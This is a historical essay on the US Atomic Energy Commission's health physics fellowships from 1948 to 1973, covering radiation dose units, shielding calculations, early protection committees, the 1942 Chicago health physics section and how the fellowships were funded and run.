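# The Atomic Energy Commission's health physics fellowships and the making of a radiation safety profession

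## What does a health physicist do, and who did this work before 1942?

Health physics is the profession of protecting people from ionizing radiation. Health physicists measure radiation, set controls against it and check that nobody receives more than the limits allow. Doctors and physicists did such work on a small scale from the 1890s, but it became a separate occupation only in the Second World War, when the United States built the atomic bomb. From 1948 to 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the country's nuclear programme, paid for graduate students to study health physics. Each spent an academic year at a university and a summer at a national laboratory such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The AEC was in effect building a safety profession for a new technology, which makes its fellowships a possible precedent for training the people who now test AI systems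 for serious dangers.

### Radiation and dose

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can damage or kill living cells. X-ray tubes produce it, and radioactive materials give it off as their atoms decay. The types differ greatly in how far they travel, according to the US National Bureau of Standards' 1954 handbook *Protection Against Radiations from Radium, Cobalt-60, and Cesium-137*. Alpha particles stop within a few centimetres of air. Beta particles go further, but a thin layer of metal or plastic stops them. Gamma rays, which resemble X-rays, pass through people and walls, and only thick concrete, steel or lead weakens them much.

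External exposure comes from a source outside the body and ends when the person moves away. Long overexposure of the hands dries and reddens the skin, makes the nails brittle and can lead to ulcers and cancer; overexposure of the whole body can depress the bone marrow or cause leukaemia. Internal exposure begins when someone swallows or inhales radioactive material, or takes it in through a cut, and moving away does not stop it. It also changes which materials are most dangerous. An alpha emitter that is harmless in a sealed capsule becomes one of the worst hazards once it settles in bone. The 1954 handbook therefore limited the amount in a worker's body to 90 microcuries of caesium-137, 3 of cobalt-60 and 0.1 of radium.

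Wartime remedies were crude. In August 1944 Donald Mastick, a young chemist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accidentally swallowed about ten micrograms of plutonium. The site's doctor pumped his stomach, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017). Plutonium was so scarce that Mastick then had to recover it from the stomach contents himself.

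Dose is the quantity of radiation a person receives. The unit for X-rays and gamma rays at the time was the roentgen, which measures the electric charge they release in a known mass of air. The rad measures the energy the irradiated material absorbs, and one rad is 100 ergs per gram. The rem multiplies the rad by a factor for the type of radiation, which in the handbook was 20 for alpha particles and 1 for gamma rays. For gamma rays from outside the body, a dose has nearly the same value in all three units.

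The permissible dose was the amount of radiation a worker might receive in a given period. In 1954 the weekly limit was 0.3 roentgen for the whole body, or double that for people of 45 and over, and 1.5 roentgens for the hands and forearms. The 1954 handbook defined the permissible dose as one "not expected to cause detectable bodily injury" during a person's lifetime, given what was then known. Its 1960 successor, the National Bureau of Standards' *Protection Against Radiations*, dropped the reference to injury and defined it as the most that a person "shall be permitted to receive" in a stated time.

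### Time, distance and shielding

Health physicists can reduce an external dose by keeping people further from the source, shortening their time near it, or putting heavy material in between. These measures trade off against each other, so with more shielding, for example, people can stay near the source longer for the same dose.

Take 10 curies of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that reactors produce. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second.) According to the National Bureau of Standards handbook of 1954, a person 12 feet from a bare cobalt source receives 0.3 roentgen after 3,000 millicurie-hours, which works out at about 1.3 roentgens an hour at 1 metre for each curie. Radiation from a small source spreads out as it travels, so the dose rate falls with the square of the distance:

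dose rate in roentgens an hour = 1.3 × curies ÷ (distance in metres)²

Ten curies therefore give about 13 roentgens an hour at 1 metre and a sixteenth of that, about 0.8, at 4 metres. Dividing the weekly limit of 0.3 roentgen by the dose rate gives the time a worker may stay.

| Position | Roentgens an hour | Time to reach 0.3 roentgen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, no lead | 13 | 1.4 minutes |
| 2 metres, no lead | 3.3 | 5.5 minutes |
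| 4 metres, no lead | 0.8 | 22 minutes |
| 4 metres, 5 cm of lead, by half-value layers | 0.045 | 6.6 hours |
| 4 metres, 5 cm of lead, by the 1954 lead table | 0.07 | 4.4 hours |

A half-value layer is the thickness of a material that halves the dose rate. For cobalt-60 in lead it is 1.2 cm, a figure OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, still gives in its *Shielding Layer Examples*. Five centimetres of lead is a little over four half-value layers, so about one part in 18 of the radiation gets through. This calculation treats every gamma ray that strikes a lead atom as stopped, but some only change direction and come out the far side. The handbook's table of lead thicknesses implies that about one part in 12 gets through, and this scattering is the most likely reason for the difference. Neither answer includes radiation that bounces off the walls and floor and reaches the worker around the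 edge of the lead. A worker who had to spend a full 48-hour week at that spot would need somewhat more than 9 cm of lead.

The designer of a permanent room reverses the calculation to find how much radiation a wall may let through. The handbook's formula is B = 0.3D²/(WT), where B is the fraction that may pass, D is the distance from the source in metres, W is the weekly exposure at 1 metre in roentgens, and T is the share of the time that someone is on the far side. If the 10-curie source is out of its container for ten hours a week, W is 130. The wall in front of a constantly occupied desk 4 metres away may then let through only about 1/27 of the radiation. For a stairway, the handbook sets T at 1/16, so the same wall may let through more than half.

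These answers depend on the dose limit. The national committee behind the handbook tightened its recommendations in 1957, and an insert of April 1958 set the average for designers to plan for at 0.1 roentgen a week. At that rate, the 22 minutes at 4 metres becomes about seven. The committee's main reason was the average dose to the whole population, rather than any particular injury among workers.

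### The job

The sum is easy, but getting the right numbers for it is harder. A wrong reading can be worse than none, because Geiger counters may fail to respond at all in very intense radiation, which, as the 1954 handbook warned, gives inexperienced people "a false sense of security". The person holding the meter has to know what it cannot detect. He also has to find out where people actually stand and for how long, which a floor plan does not show.

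The National Bureau of Standards handbook of 1960 lists the duties of a "radiation protection officer", the health physicist's usual post in a hospital or laboratory. The officer taught new staff to work safely and kept each person's exposure as far below the limit as was practicable. He made sure people wore film badges (photographic film that darkens when exposed to radiation) or pocket dosimeters, and he kept the records. He surveyed rooms, posted warnings, had sealed sources tested for leaks and knew where every source was. If someone received an excessive dose, he had to find the cause and prevent it from happening again. He was responsible to the "user", the person or institution that controlled the sources, so he advised the same organisation whose work he checked.

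Health physicists' authority varied from site to site. Karl Morgan, who directed health physics at Oak Ridge from 1944 to 1972, recalled in a 1995 interview, the Department of Energy's *Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D*, that workmen there would not dig a trench or climb down a ladder inside a marked area unless one of his surveyors was present with instruments. Morgan was praising his own people more than twenty years after he left them, and he thought other sites did worse. Still, his anecdote conveys the daily work better than the handbook does.

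### Protection before the war

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors began using them at once. Organised protection began in April 1899, when the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of harm, according to Kathren and Tarr's *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (1974). The committee had little data, much of it contradictory, and many people firmly believed that X-rays were harmless. Some doctors blamed the injuries on static electricity or on the sensitivity of individual patients, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, showed by experiment that X-rays could kill guinea pigs and their unborn young. He put lead housings round his tubes and advised against X-raying pregnant women. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine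 Before the Manhattan Project* (2017) mentions a manufacturer of X-ray tubes who carried a photographic plate and developed it every night to see whether he had been exposed. The idea did not catch on at the time, but the film badge later used the same principle.

Little followed for sixteen years. In June 1915 British radiologists unanimously adopted a resolution by Cecil Lyster, a London colleague, calling for strict rules to protect X-ray operators. The American Roentgen Ray Society formed a standing committee on protection in September 1920 under Henry Pancoast, a Philadelphia radiologist. Kathren and Tarr think it was probably the first permanent committee of its kind anywhere. Three of its seven members were physicists.

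None of these bodies had yet set a numerical limit for a safe dose, and they lacked a generally accepted unit for measuring dose. In 1924 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller based a limit on the dose that visibly reddens skin, proposing that an X-ray worker should receive no more than a hundredth of it in a month. Inkret, Meinhold and Taschner, in *Protection Standards*, put this at about 70 rem a year. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed a similar limit, a tenth of the skin-reddening dose in a year, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) timeline. Both men used the idea of a "tolerance dose", a level assumed to do the body no harm.

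International agreement on the roentgen came in 1928, and limits in roentgens followed. The international protection committee set a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day in 1934. Its American counterpart halved that to 0.1 in 1936, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), and the American limit then applied throughout the wartime bomb project. By 1958, designers allowed an average of only 0.1 roentgen a week.

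The same committee had to consider internal exposure because of radium. Factories had employed women to paint watch dials with radium paint, and many of them died from the radium they had taken into their bodies. The committee used a study of these cases to set a limit of 0.1 microgram of radium in the body, published in 1941. That amount has an activity of about 0.1 microcurie, which was still the limit in the 1954 handbook.

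The American committee began in 1929 under the sponsorship of the National Bureau of Standards, and Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the Bureau, chaired it. It was small and purely advisory, and most of its members came from the radiological societies and X-ray manufacturers. Its rules, such as those in the Bureau's *Radium Protection*, dealt largely with how hospitals should store, handle and move radium. Few American scientists then had any training or experience in X-rays and radium, according to the biographical study *Lauriston Taylor* (2025). Those who did were mostly radiologists with patients to see, plus a few hospital physicists. Kathren and Tarr found hardly anyone before the war who gave even half their time to protection. Nobody had founded a professional society for the work, and there was little need for one with so few people doing it.

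### Chicago, 1942

The atomic bomb project made radiation protection a larger task. In 1942 the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was a cover for nuclear research, was preparing to build the world's first reactor. Its director, the physicist Arthur Compton, hired the radiologist Robert Stone to head a Health Division, and health physics became one of the division's four sections. Ernest Wollan, who had studied cosmic rays and worked at the Chicago Tumor Institute, led the section. His first task was to work out how much shielding the reactor would need. The reactor first ran on 2 December 1942.

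Kathren and Tarr treat this section as the start of the profession because it was the first distinct administrative unit for radiation protection. They count eight members: Wollan, Herbert Parker, Carl Gamertsfelder, Karl Morgan, James Hart, Robert Coveyou, O. G. Landsverk and L. A. Pardue. The idea of eight founders in 1942 probably took shape later. Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), the consortium that administered the AEC fellowships in later years, lists seven in *Why Did They Call It That?*. It leaves out Landsverk and notes that some people add a John Rose. Morgan came to Chicago only in 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Health Physicist Karl Z. Morgan, Ph.D* (1995). He had been teaching physics at a small college in North Carolina and studying cosmic rays. He says in the interview that when he heard he would join the health physics group, he made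 for the door, protesting that he had "never even heard of health physics".

The name "health physics" was new and partly a disguise. Nobody knows for certain who coined it, though ORAU thinks it was most likely Stone or Compton. Stone explained in 1946 that the field used physical methods to detect hazards to health. Parker maintained that the words were chosen to reveal nothing. Raymond Finkle, another early member of the Health Division, gave both reasons, saying that the section did the division's physics and that "radiation protection" might have drawn unwelcome interest. The accounts are largely compatible, because an outsider would learn little from the name, yet it fit the people who bore it, who were mostly physicists working on health.

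Stone looked for a bodily sign of how much radiation a person had absorbed, but found nothing better than blood counts, which vary too much from person to person to be reliable. The group therefore had to rely on physical measurement. Wollan's team improved film badges and pocket dosimeters and built a detector for fast neutrons, while Parker worked on the units that led to the rem. Parker had come closest to doing this work before, as a medical physicist in Seattle. The others knew general physics and learned the rest on the job.

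The team moved to Oak Ridge in 1943, and the next year Parker, Gamertsfelder and Hart left to organise radiation protection at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. Wollan went back to pure physics. Morgan stayed and took charge at Oak Ridge, where a formal training course began in 1944. Its graduates later made up much of the founding membership of the Health Physics Society. In the autumn of 1945, after the war ended, the Chicago researchers learned that their laboratory would close and that they should look for other jobs, according to a memoir by one of them, published by Argonne National Laboratory.

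The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project from the Army to the new AEC at the start of 1947. The AEC owned the bomb factories and a chain of laboratories, chiefly Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Argonne (the successor to the Chicago laboratory), but contractors ran them from day to day. The AEC made weapons, paid for research and promoted civilian uses of atomic energy, and it also regulated the hazards of all this work until Congress split it up in 1975. Oak Ridge began shipping radioisotopes to hospitals and universities in 1946, and supplied cancer researchers free of charge, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine After the Manhattan Project* (2017). The nuclear weapons complex alone grew from about 55,000 government and contractor employees in 1947 to more than 142,000 in 1952, according to figures ORAU obtained from the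 Department of Energy's historian.

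## Why did the government train health physicists instead of hiring them?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) trained health physicists because there were very few to hire. At the end of 1949 the United States had about 375 professional health physicists, including those at hospitals and research stations as well as the AEC's own sites, according to the AEC's *Quarterly Progress Report* (1950). A laboratory that wanted an experienced one usually had to take one from another employer, which left that employer short. The AEC's contractors did hire physicists and let them learn the work on the job, but the AEC expected demand to keep growing and thought people could learn more from a course.

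### Growing demand

Hanford had three plutonium reactors running by early 1945, and its health physicists had to monitor the workers, the air, the river and the waste. Record-keeping alone became a large operation, and in late 1949 the AEC was finishing a $190,000 building there for radiation meters and exposure records. Some problems were new to everyone. In February 1949 the AEC's medical advisers discussed radioactive particles at Hanford and Oak Ridge, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1949). New sand filters at Hanford stopped most of the particles, but the AEC still needed to find out what inhaling one did to a person.

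The AEC also had national laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Brookhaven, on Long Island. Time's *AEC Unlimited* put the number of scientists and technicians in the whole programme at about 6,500 in mid-1949, or at least 17 for every health physicist. That ratio does not prove a shortage, since many of the 6,500 presumably never handled anything radioactive. AEC officials provided better evidence in early 1948, when they wrote of a "critical shortage of trained personnel" in biology and medicine as well as health physics.

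Radioisotope use spread radiation safety work far beyond the AEC's sites. The AEC's ninth semiannual report (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951) listed the radioactive shipments Oak Ridge had made to American users.

| Period | Shipments | For medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| August 1946 to June 1947 | 945 | 407 |
| July 1947 to June 1948 | 2,191 | 884 |
| July 1948 to June 1949 | 3,575 | 1,564 |
| July 1949 to June 1950 | 5,298 | 2,594 |
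| July to November 1950 (five months) | 2,580 | 1,258 |

These figures probably overstate the growth in risk. Two-thirds of the shipments were iodine-131, which loses half its activity in about eight days, or phosphorus-32, which takes about two weeks, so hospitals had to keep reordering. The number of users is a better guide to how many places needed somebody who understood protection. That number rose from 160 institutions in 1947 to 305 in 1949 and 485 by December 1950. Most of these institutions probably had too little work for a full-time health physicist. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies (ORINS), the university consortium later renamed ORAU, ran a four-week course for ordinary users on handling isotopes safely. The course taught 194 scientists and technicians in 1950.

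A few users wanted much more dangerous sources. With the M. D. Anderson Hospital in Texas, the AEC was developing a machine to treat deep tumours with 1,000 curies of cobalt-60, which it estimated was equivalent to two-thirds of the world's known supply of refined radium. A bare source of that size gives about 1,300 roentgens an hour at 1 metre, so a person standing there would receive the weekly limit in less than a second. Shields Warren, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, toured the sites that held radioactive materials and thought universities were the least prepared for an accident, according to the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Atomic Energy Commission Washington Meeting* (1948).

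The rules also gave health physicists more to measure. In December 1950 the AEC set limits for ten radioactive materials in drinking water, air and the body. It let a worker's external dose reach twice the weekly limit in a single week if the average over a period of up to three months stayed within the limit. A supervisor could use that flexibility only if someone had kept good records of every worker's dose.

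In January 1951 Congress voted $1.065 billion to expand the weapons programme with new production facilities, including plants at Savannah River in South Carolina and near Paducah, Kentucky. The AEC had decided to train health physicists three years earlier, so this expansion cannot have been the original reason, though it made the decision look prudent.

### The possible recruits

Radiologists knew the most about what radiation does to people, but they were used to X-ray tubes and sealed radium, while the AEC had neutrons, plutonium dust and liquid waste. Many doctors would also have needed to relearn some physics. In May 1948 AEC officials expected that fellows from medicine or biology might be "rusty" in elementary college mathematics and physics, and planned to send them back to that level where necessary. Radiologists would have been better prepared than most, but employers were competing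 for doctors of every kind. When the AEC planned cancer hospitals at its laboratories, Ernest Goodpasture, a pathologist on its advisory committee, thought the hospitals would take people the medical schools needed. The AEC did train physicians for industrial medicine, but in a separate programme that had only two fellows in 1950–51.

Hospital physicists came closest to what the AEC wanted. They already measured doses and calculated shielding, and they were used to working beside doctors. Herbert Parker had been one. They would have had to learn about neutrons and industrial-scale contamination, but anyone else would have had more to learn. However, there were very few of them, and the isotope programme was giving hospitals more for them to do. Nearly half of the radioactive shipments went for medical treatment. Hiring a physicist away from a hospital would have left it with one fewer person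 to oversee its use of radioactive iodine.

Industrial hygienists traced harmful dusts, fumes and solvents in factories and worked out how to keep them out of people's lungs. Their methods suited uranium well, because it is a chemical poison as well as a radioactive one. They also had plenty to do. In June 1949 the AEC's medical advisers heard about uranium mining and processing on the Colorado Plateau and noted that harmful agents in many of these operations exceeded the levels considered safe, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine, Sixteenth Meeting* (1949). At the same meeting James Sterner, the head of industrial medicine at Eastman Kodak, reported on a survey of health hazards he had made for the AEC. So the AEC did draw on people from industrial health, but a typical hygienist lacked the physics to deal with hazards such as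 gamma rays, which can pass through walls and can't be controlled by ventilation.

A hygienist could have learned the physics, just as a physicist could learn some toxicology. Some hygienists later objected to having a separate profession, and their objection is hard to refute. The AEC preferred physicists partly because they had been on hand in 1942.

The AEC's laboratories had many research physicists who understood radiation and could build their own instruments. But they generally knew little biology, and their understanding of radiation did not always protect them from it. In the late 1940s, several physicists who had worked with cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, developed cataracts. A National Research Council committee sent questionnaires to high-voltage laboratories across the country and found a few more cases. The data were incomplete, and the physicists may not have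 been careless, since nobody had good figures for how much of this radiation an eye could tolerate. But health physicists had to know such limits or find them out, and being skilled with a cyclotron did not prepare a physicist to do that.

Physicists could also be hard to keep, as Wollan's return to pure physics suggests. Someone trained in research could easily see checking other people's exposure as an interruption to their career.

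### Learning by trial and error

Physicists filled most of the first health physics posts. Morgan (1964), in *Graduate Programs for the Health Physicist in the United States*, recalled that no formal instruction was available to them and that they learned by experience and by trial and error.

Some of what they learned was not in any physics textbook. At the May 1948 meeting in Washington, somebody asked how much radioactivity a laboratory could safely leave in its liquid waste. Morgan replied that nobody could name a level that would definitely be acceptable. A laboratory might calculate how far a river would dilute its waste, but material downstream could take up and concentrate a particular substance, which would make the calculation wrong. Plants and small animals can do this, and larger animals and people then eat them. A physicist could easily follow this argument once someone pointed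 it out, but might not think of it alone.

Errors could also injure people. Attendees at the same meeting heard about four men who had handled filters from drone aircraft that sampled the gases around the recent bomb tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific. The men thought they could avoid irradiating their whole bodies, so they did not use tongs. Within a day their fingers were tingling, and three of the men developed blisters. Gioacchino Failla, a physicist at Columbia University, judged from how quickly the symptoms appeared that their hands had received thousands of roentgens. A man who had used tongs throughout had a meter reading of 1 roentgen, though a meter worn on the body would not record the dose to the hands.

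The injured men knew something about radiation, but they mistakenly applied that knowledge only to the body as a whole. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so fingers 1 cm away receive about 900 times as much as fingers 30 cm away. Real filters are too large for that figure to be exact, but the large difference is why tongs mattered so much. Anyone who had worked through this calculation in a classroom would have been less likely to make the same mistake.

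### From the Oak Ridge course to the fellowships

According to Morgan, Oak Ridge's health physics organisation had three branches from the beginning: day-to-day protection, research, and education and training. The formal course that started in 1944 therefore developed inside a working laboratory that already had the instruments, the hazards and the experienced people.

That arrangement left universities out, and they could not easily have started courses of their own because much of the relevant knowledge was held at secret installations, which instructors could enter only with the government's permission. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine, Seventh Meeting* (1948) record Failla's suggestion that university instructors spend a summer at an AEC site before planning their courses, so that they would understand what their students needed. The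 laboratories' health physicists could help them prepare. The minutes also include a suggestion that the AEC obtain security clearances for the visiting instructors in advance.

Manufacturers had adapted much faster. In 1950, 84 American companies were making 180 types of radiation instrument, up from 67 companies and 102 types a year earlier, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Progress Report* (1950). Geiger counters were becoming easy to buy, but it was still hard to find people who could tell when a reading was unreliable.

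The AEC's commissioners approved a training programme in the medical and biological side of atomic energy on 28 January 1948 and asked the National Research Council to run it. The programme would train some health physics fellows at a "technical level", for practical work, and prepare others for research. Failla wanted the best health physics applicants to go on to a doctorate in biophysics, because AEC sites, universities and industry all wanted first-rate people.

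Two of those three destinations lay outside the AEC. This may be the best economic argument for central funding, although the AEC's advisers did not put it that way. A contractor that spent a year training someone might lose that person to a hospital or a rival laboratory, so each employer had a reason to train people only for its own needs or to wait for others to train them. The AEC had less reason to mind where its fellows went, because it supplied the isotopes that were creating work for health physicists elsewhere and bore much of the blame if users had accidents.

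The AEC explained in early 1950 that the courses at Oak Ridge and the University of Rochester gave health physicists training "of a more comprehensive nature than is possible with on-the-job training", and that the need for such people would grow with atomic production and the use of isotopes. It offered no comparison between people who had taken a course and people who had not, but its claim about training is plausible. Someone who learned the work at a plutonium plant would know that plant's hazards thoroughly but might never see a hospital's radium or a cyclotron.

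Cost may also have been a reason. The AEC told Congress that unjustifiably strict exposure limits would make its plants expensive and inefficient, and that it wanted the best level of protection rather than the highest. Its medical advisers, discussing hazard pay in March 1948, recommended treating exposure within the permissible dose as not hazardous to health. Both positions depended on measurements that workers and managers would believe. The AEC did not give this as a reason for the fellowships, but an agency that intended to operate close to its exposure limits needed people who could tell when it had reached them.

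### The first intakes

By May 1948 the AEC admitted that it had launched its fellowship programme in a hurry, and that its appointments policy and distribution of information were in a poor state. In the first health physics group, 13 students completed the regular courses in September 1949. Eight took health physics posts and five returned to university for further study. Another 24 students began that October, 21 of them at Oak Ridge and Rochester. The other three, two at the University of Minnesota and one at the California Institute of Technology, took more advanced work in radiation biophysics.

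Plenty of science graduates were willing to enter health physics if someone paid for a year's study. In spring 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission reported that roughly 190 people had applied for the 40 fellowships starting that autumn. It is less clear whether the applicants would have come without the money, or whether those who were turned down entered the field another way.

The fellowships supplemented hiring but did not replace it. Eight new health physicists added only about 2% to a workforce of 375, while employment in the nuclear weapons complex grew by roughly 21% a year on average between 1947 and 1952. If the need for health physicists had grown at the same rate, the country would have required nearly 80 more in the year after the 1949 count, before replacing anyone who left. Even 40 fellows would have met only about half of that need, and less if a third or more of them went on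 studying, as in 1949. This estimate is rough, since not every new job in the complex involved radiation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most new health physicists were still hired from other fields and learned at work.

### Did the government create the profession?

The government built the reactors that made radiation protection a full-time job and paid the contractors who employed the first health physicists. It also controlled much of the knowledge that a course would have to teach. Universities began teaching the subject with government money and help.

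But the people and most of their skills came from elsewhere. Universities had trained the Chicago physicists, and the pre-war protection committees had supplied the dose limits. The Oak Ridge course was already more than two years old when the AEC took over the laboratory in 1947. More than 360 people were already doing the work when the first eight fellows took up their posts.

The government created the jobs and filled them with physicists before it set up a regular way of educating their successors. The fellowships could not have produced the original expertise, because the AEC needed people who already had it to teach the fellows.

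## How did the fellowships work?

A health physics fellowship paid for about a year of full-time training, split between an approved university and an AEC laboratory. ORINS, the university consortium at Oak Ridge, ran the programme from the 1950–51 intake until it ended in 1973. The AEC first called the awards radiological physics fellowships because they covered some hospital physics as well as radiation protection. It still used that name in late 1957 but had switched to "health physics" by 1963.

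### From the National Research Council to ORINS

The first health physics fellows were a small part of a much larger scheme. In 1948 the AEC began paying for graduate and postdoctoral study in all the sciences and hired the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to select the fellows. According to *ORAU*, a history of the consortium by Pollard, Andrews and colleagues (1980), the AEC supported the trainees on Oak Ridge's existing course as a special group within the scheme.

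This arrangement lasted only two years. In a rider to the 1950 Independent Offices Appropriation Act, Congress barred payments to fellows until they had been found loyal. After a long debate, the National Research Council decided to make no new appointments but continued to oversee its existing fellows.

The rule probably made little difference to health physicists. A botanist could hold an AEC fellowship without access to secret information, but health physics fellows trained inside AEC laboratories and would most likely have needed a security clearance anyway. They still lost their administrator, because it also ran the programme for fellows in other fields.

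The AEC asked four of its contractors to set up regional boards for the general fellowships. It dropped the boards after a year because they lacked uniformity and the programme no longer had a national identity. The health physics fellowships never had regional boards. ORINS took responsibility for them in 1949, starting with the fellows who would begin in autumn 1950, and took over the general fellowships in July 1951.

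ORINS had grown out of the ambitions of southern universities, few of which had done much graduate teaching or research before the war. In late 1945 William Pollard, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, and several colleagues were planning an institute of nuclear studies near the wartime laboratory. Paul Kruesi, an influential trustee, told them the project was too big for one university. On 8 November they met scientists from the laboratory, including Ernest Wollan and Karl Morgan, for dinner in Knoxville to discuss a joint scheme. Fourteen southern universities founded ORINS the following year, with Pollard as its first executive director. David Lilienthal, soon to be the AEC's first chairman, argued that southern universities should manage the institute but that it should be open to people from anywhere. With that policy, ORINS could reasonably run a national programme and send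 half its fellows to New York State.

The general fellowships did not last. By 1952–53 the new National Science Foundation expected to have about $1.4 million for fellowships, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected to keep only specialised programmes such as industrial medicine and health physics. The Foundation's awards had the same purpose as the AEC's general fellowships and did not require anyone to determine a fellow's loyalty. But they were not designed to produce health physicists, so the AEC still had a reason to fund that training.

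### Applying in 1952

*Radiological Physics* (1952), a January notice in Physics Today, gave the terms for fellowships starting that autumn. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree by the time the fellowship began, preferably in physics, chemistry or engineering, with a second subject such as mathematics or biophysics. They could get a form from their department head, and ORINS had to receive it by 1 March. The notice listed no requirement for experience with radiation.

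He also had to be a US citizen and obtain a security clearance, which could be slow. In April 1951 eight physicians had already accepted fellowships in industrial medicine, a related programme, but the AEC was holding back the formal announcement until they were cleared, according to the AEC's *Monthly Status Report* (1951). For health physics applicants, selection and clearance both had to fit into the six months or so between the deadline and the start of term.

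A national board chose the fellows. For the 1950 intake, this was an ad hoc committee of six. An Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) status report lists its members as Walter Claus of the AEC, Elda Anderson and Russell Poor of Oak Ridge, Newton Underwood of Vanderbilt University, and Henry Blair and Newell Stannard of the University of Rochester. The committee picked 40 fellows and some alternates, presumably in case anyone withdrew or failed to get a clearance. ORINS then appointed a standing board, which included several of the same people.

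About one in five applicants for the health physics fellowships succeeded that year, compared with about one in three (149 of 436) for the general fellowships. The two groups of applicants may have differed in ability, so the lower acceptance rate does not show that the health physics fellows were better students.

A fellow received $1,500 for the year, plus $500 for a wife and $250 for each of up to two children, for a maximum of $2,500. ORINS also paid tuition and fees. The notice made no provision for husbands, although one of the people choosing the fellows, Anderson, was a woman. She had taken charge of training at the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1949, according to the Health Physics Society (2024).

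The pay was modest even for a student. The AEC's first general fellows, named in 1948, received grants starting at $1,600 for predoctoral study, according to Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1948). In 1952, an unmarried health physics fellow received slightly less than that.

By 1963 Russell Poor, director of the AEC's education division, had come to think that fellowships in general paid too little. In *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education*, Poor (1963) pointed out that many students now married around the time they graduated and that industry offered them much better salaries. Yet the AEC still had more qualified applicants than fellowships, so low stipends did not leave many places empty. They may have affected who applied, though, and would have put off people with families most.

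Poor was also considering training grants, under which the government approves a university and lets it pick its own trainees. He conceded that this gave a weaker guarantee of quality than selection by a national board, but thought a good graduate school was unlikely to choose badly. He hoped a more flexible scheme would bring back able people who had left university for a job, and he wanted to pay them extra for their experience.

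### Vanderbilt and Rochester

Until 1950 the Oak Ridge trainees took their courses at the laboratory. ORINS then arranged for Vanderbilt, in Nashville, to join the Oak Ridge part of the programme. Fellows at both Vanderbilt and Rochester could now earn graduate credit, and the Atomic Energy Commission allowed selected fellows to extend their awards and take a master's degree. This helped them because employers who had never heard of the Oak Ridge course would still recognise a master's degree.

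Vanderbilt and Rochester each took 20 fellows in 1950–51. Vanderbilt emphasised the physical sciences and health physics, with some biology, while Rochester emphasised the biological sciences, with supplementary courses in the physical sciences. Vanderbilt's fellows spent the summer at Oak Ridge and Rochester's at Brookhaven. ORINS preferred applicants with degrees in physics, chemistry or engineering for both programmes, so a typical Rochester fellow spent much of the year on subjects he had not studied before, while a typical Vanderbilt fellow built on his earlier training.

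At the end of 1949, the AEC was already finishing a $1,089,000 training building on the Rochester campus, according to the Commission. That sum would have paid 20 fellows the maximum 1952 stipend for more than 20 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rochester also trained physicians for the AEC and the building was probably not for health physicists alone, but it suggests that stipends were far from the only cost of setting up a new course.

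Work at ORINS's own medical division showed that a health physicist needed both halves of the subject. Clinics across the country were giving patients radioactive iodine and measuring how much of it the thyroid gland took up. In 1954 the division's head, Marshall Brucer, began checking how accurate these measurements were. His team bought shop-window mannequins and gave them artificial thyroids containing a known amount of a longer-lived mixture that imitated iodine-131. They sent the mannequins from clinic to clinic, where staff measured the artificial thyroids with their own instruments, and many of the results were badly wrong.

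P. R. Bell and J. E. Francis, of the Oak Ridge laboratory, worked out why the clinics' measurements were wrong. Some gamma rays scatter inside the body and lose energy before they reach the detector, and the clinics' instruments were counting these along with the rays that came straight from the thyroid. Bell and Francis built an instrument that counted only rays within a narrow band of energy, and its readings agreed well with the known amounts. The clinicians had made a mistake in physics, although they understood thyroids well. Morgan had warned, in discussing radioactive waste in rivers, that physicists could also make mistakes if they knew no biology.

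Pollard and colleagues describe the balance between the subjects but do not list individual courses. *Careers in health physics*, an Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies booklet about the fellowships, mentions radiation physics, radiation biology and radiation chemistry in its subtitle.

Shorter courses of the period give a better idea of what practical training covered. In 1953–54 the US Public Health Service offered three free two-week courses in Cincinnati, according to Physics Today. The basic course covered radiation physics. The intermediate course taught students to measure radioactive elements in the laboratory and to survey X-ray equipment, and the advanced course dealt with health problems at work. The AEC was also training civil defence instructors to monitor radiation, in courses planned to last five weeks.

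These courses were for people who already had another job, such as doctors and engineers. Someone could presumably learn to carry out a routine survey in a few weeks, but a fellow had an academic year, which left time to learn why a meter might be wrong or how a dose limit had been calculated.

### Who set the courses?

At first, Vanderbilt and Rochester each had to provide a first year that would count towards an ordinary master's degree. The fellowship board later became more specific about which courses that year should include, and its requirements applied to every participating university. Universities that wanted to join submitted proposals, and the AEC accepted those that met the requirements. Eighteen universities eventually joined.

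The AEC could therefore influence what universities taught without employing the teachers. A department that adopted the required courses could receive graduate students whose fees the government paid. Refusing meant losing only those students, but the department might then have had too few people to run the course.

The general fellowships could not have had this effect. In 1951–52 they supported 343 people at 77 universities and research institutions, seven of them abroad, according to Physics Today's *AEC Fellows for 1951–52* (1952). The fellows averaged between four and five per institution, spread across all the sciences. Only four of the 300 predoctoral fellows were in biophysics, probably the listed subject closest to health physics. Few departments would have designed a new course for one or two students, but a group of 20 was enough to fill a class.

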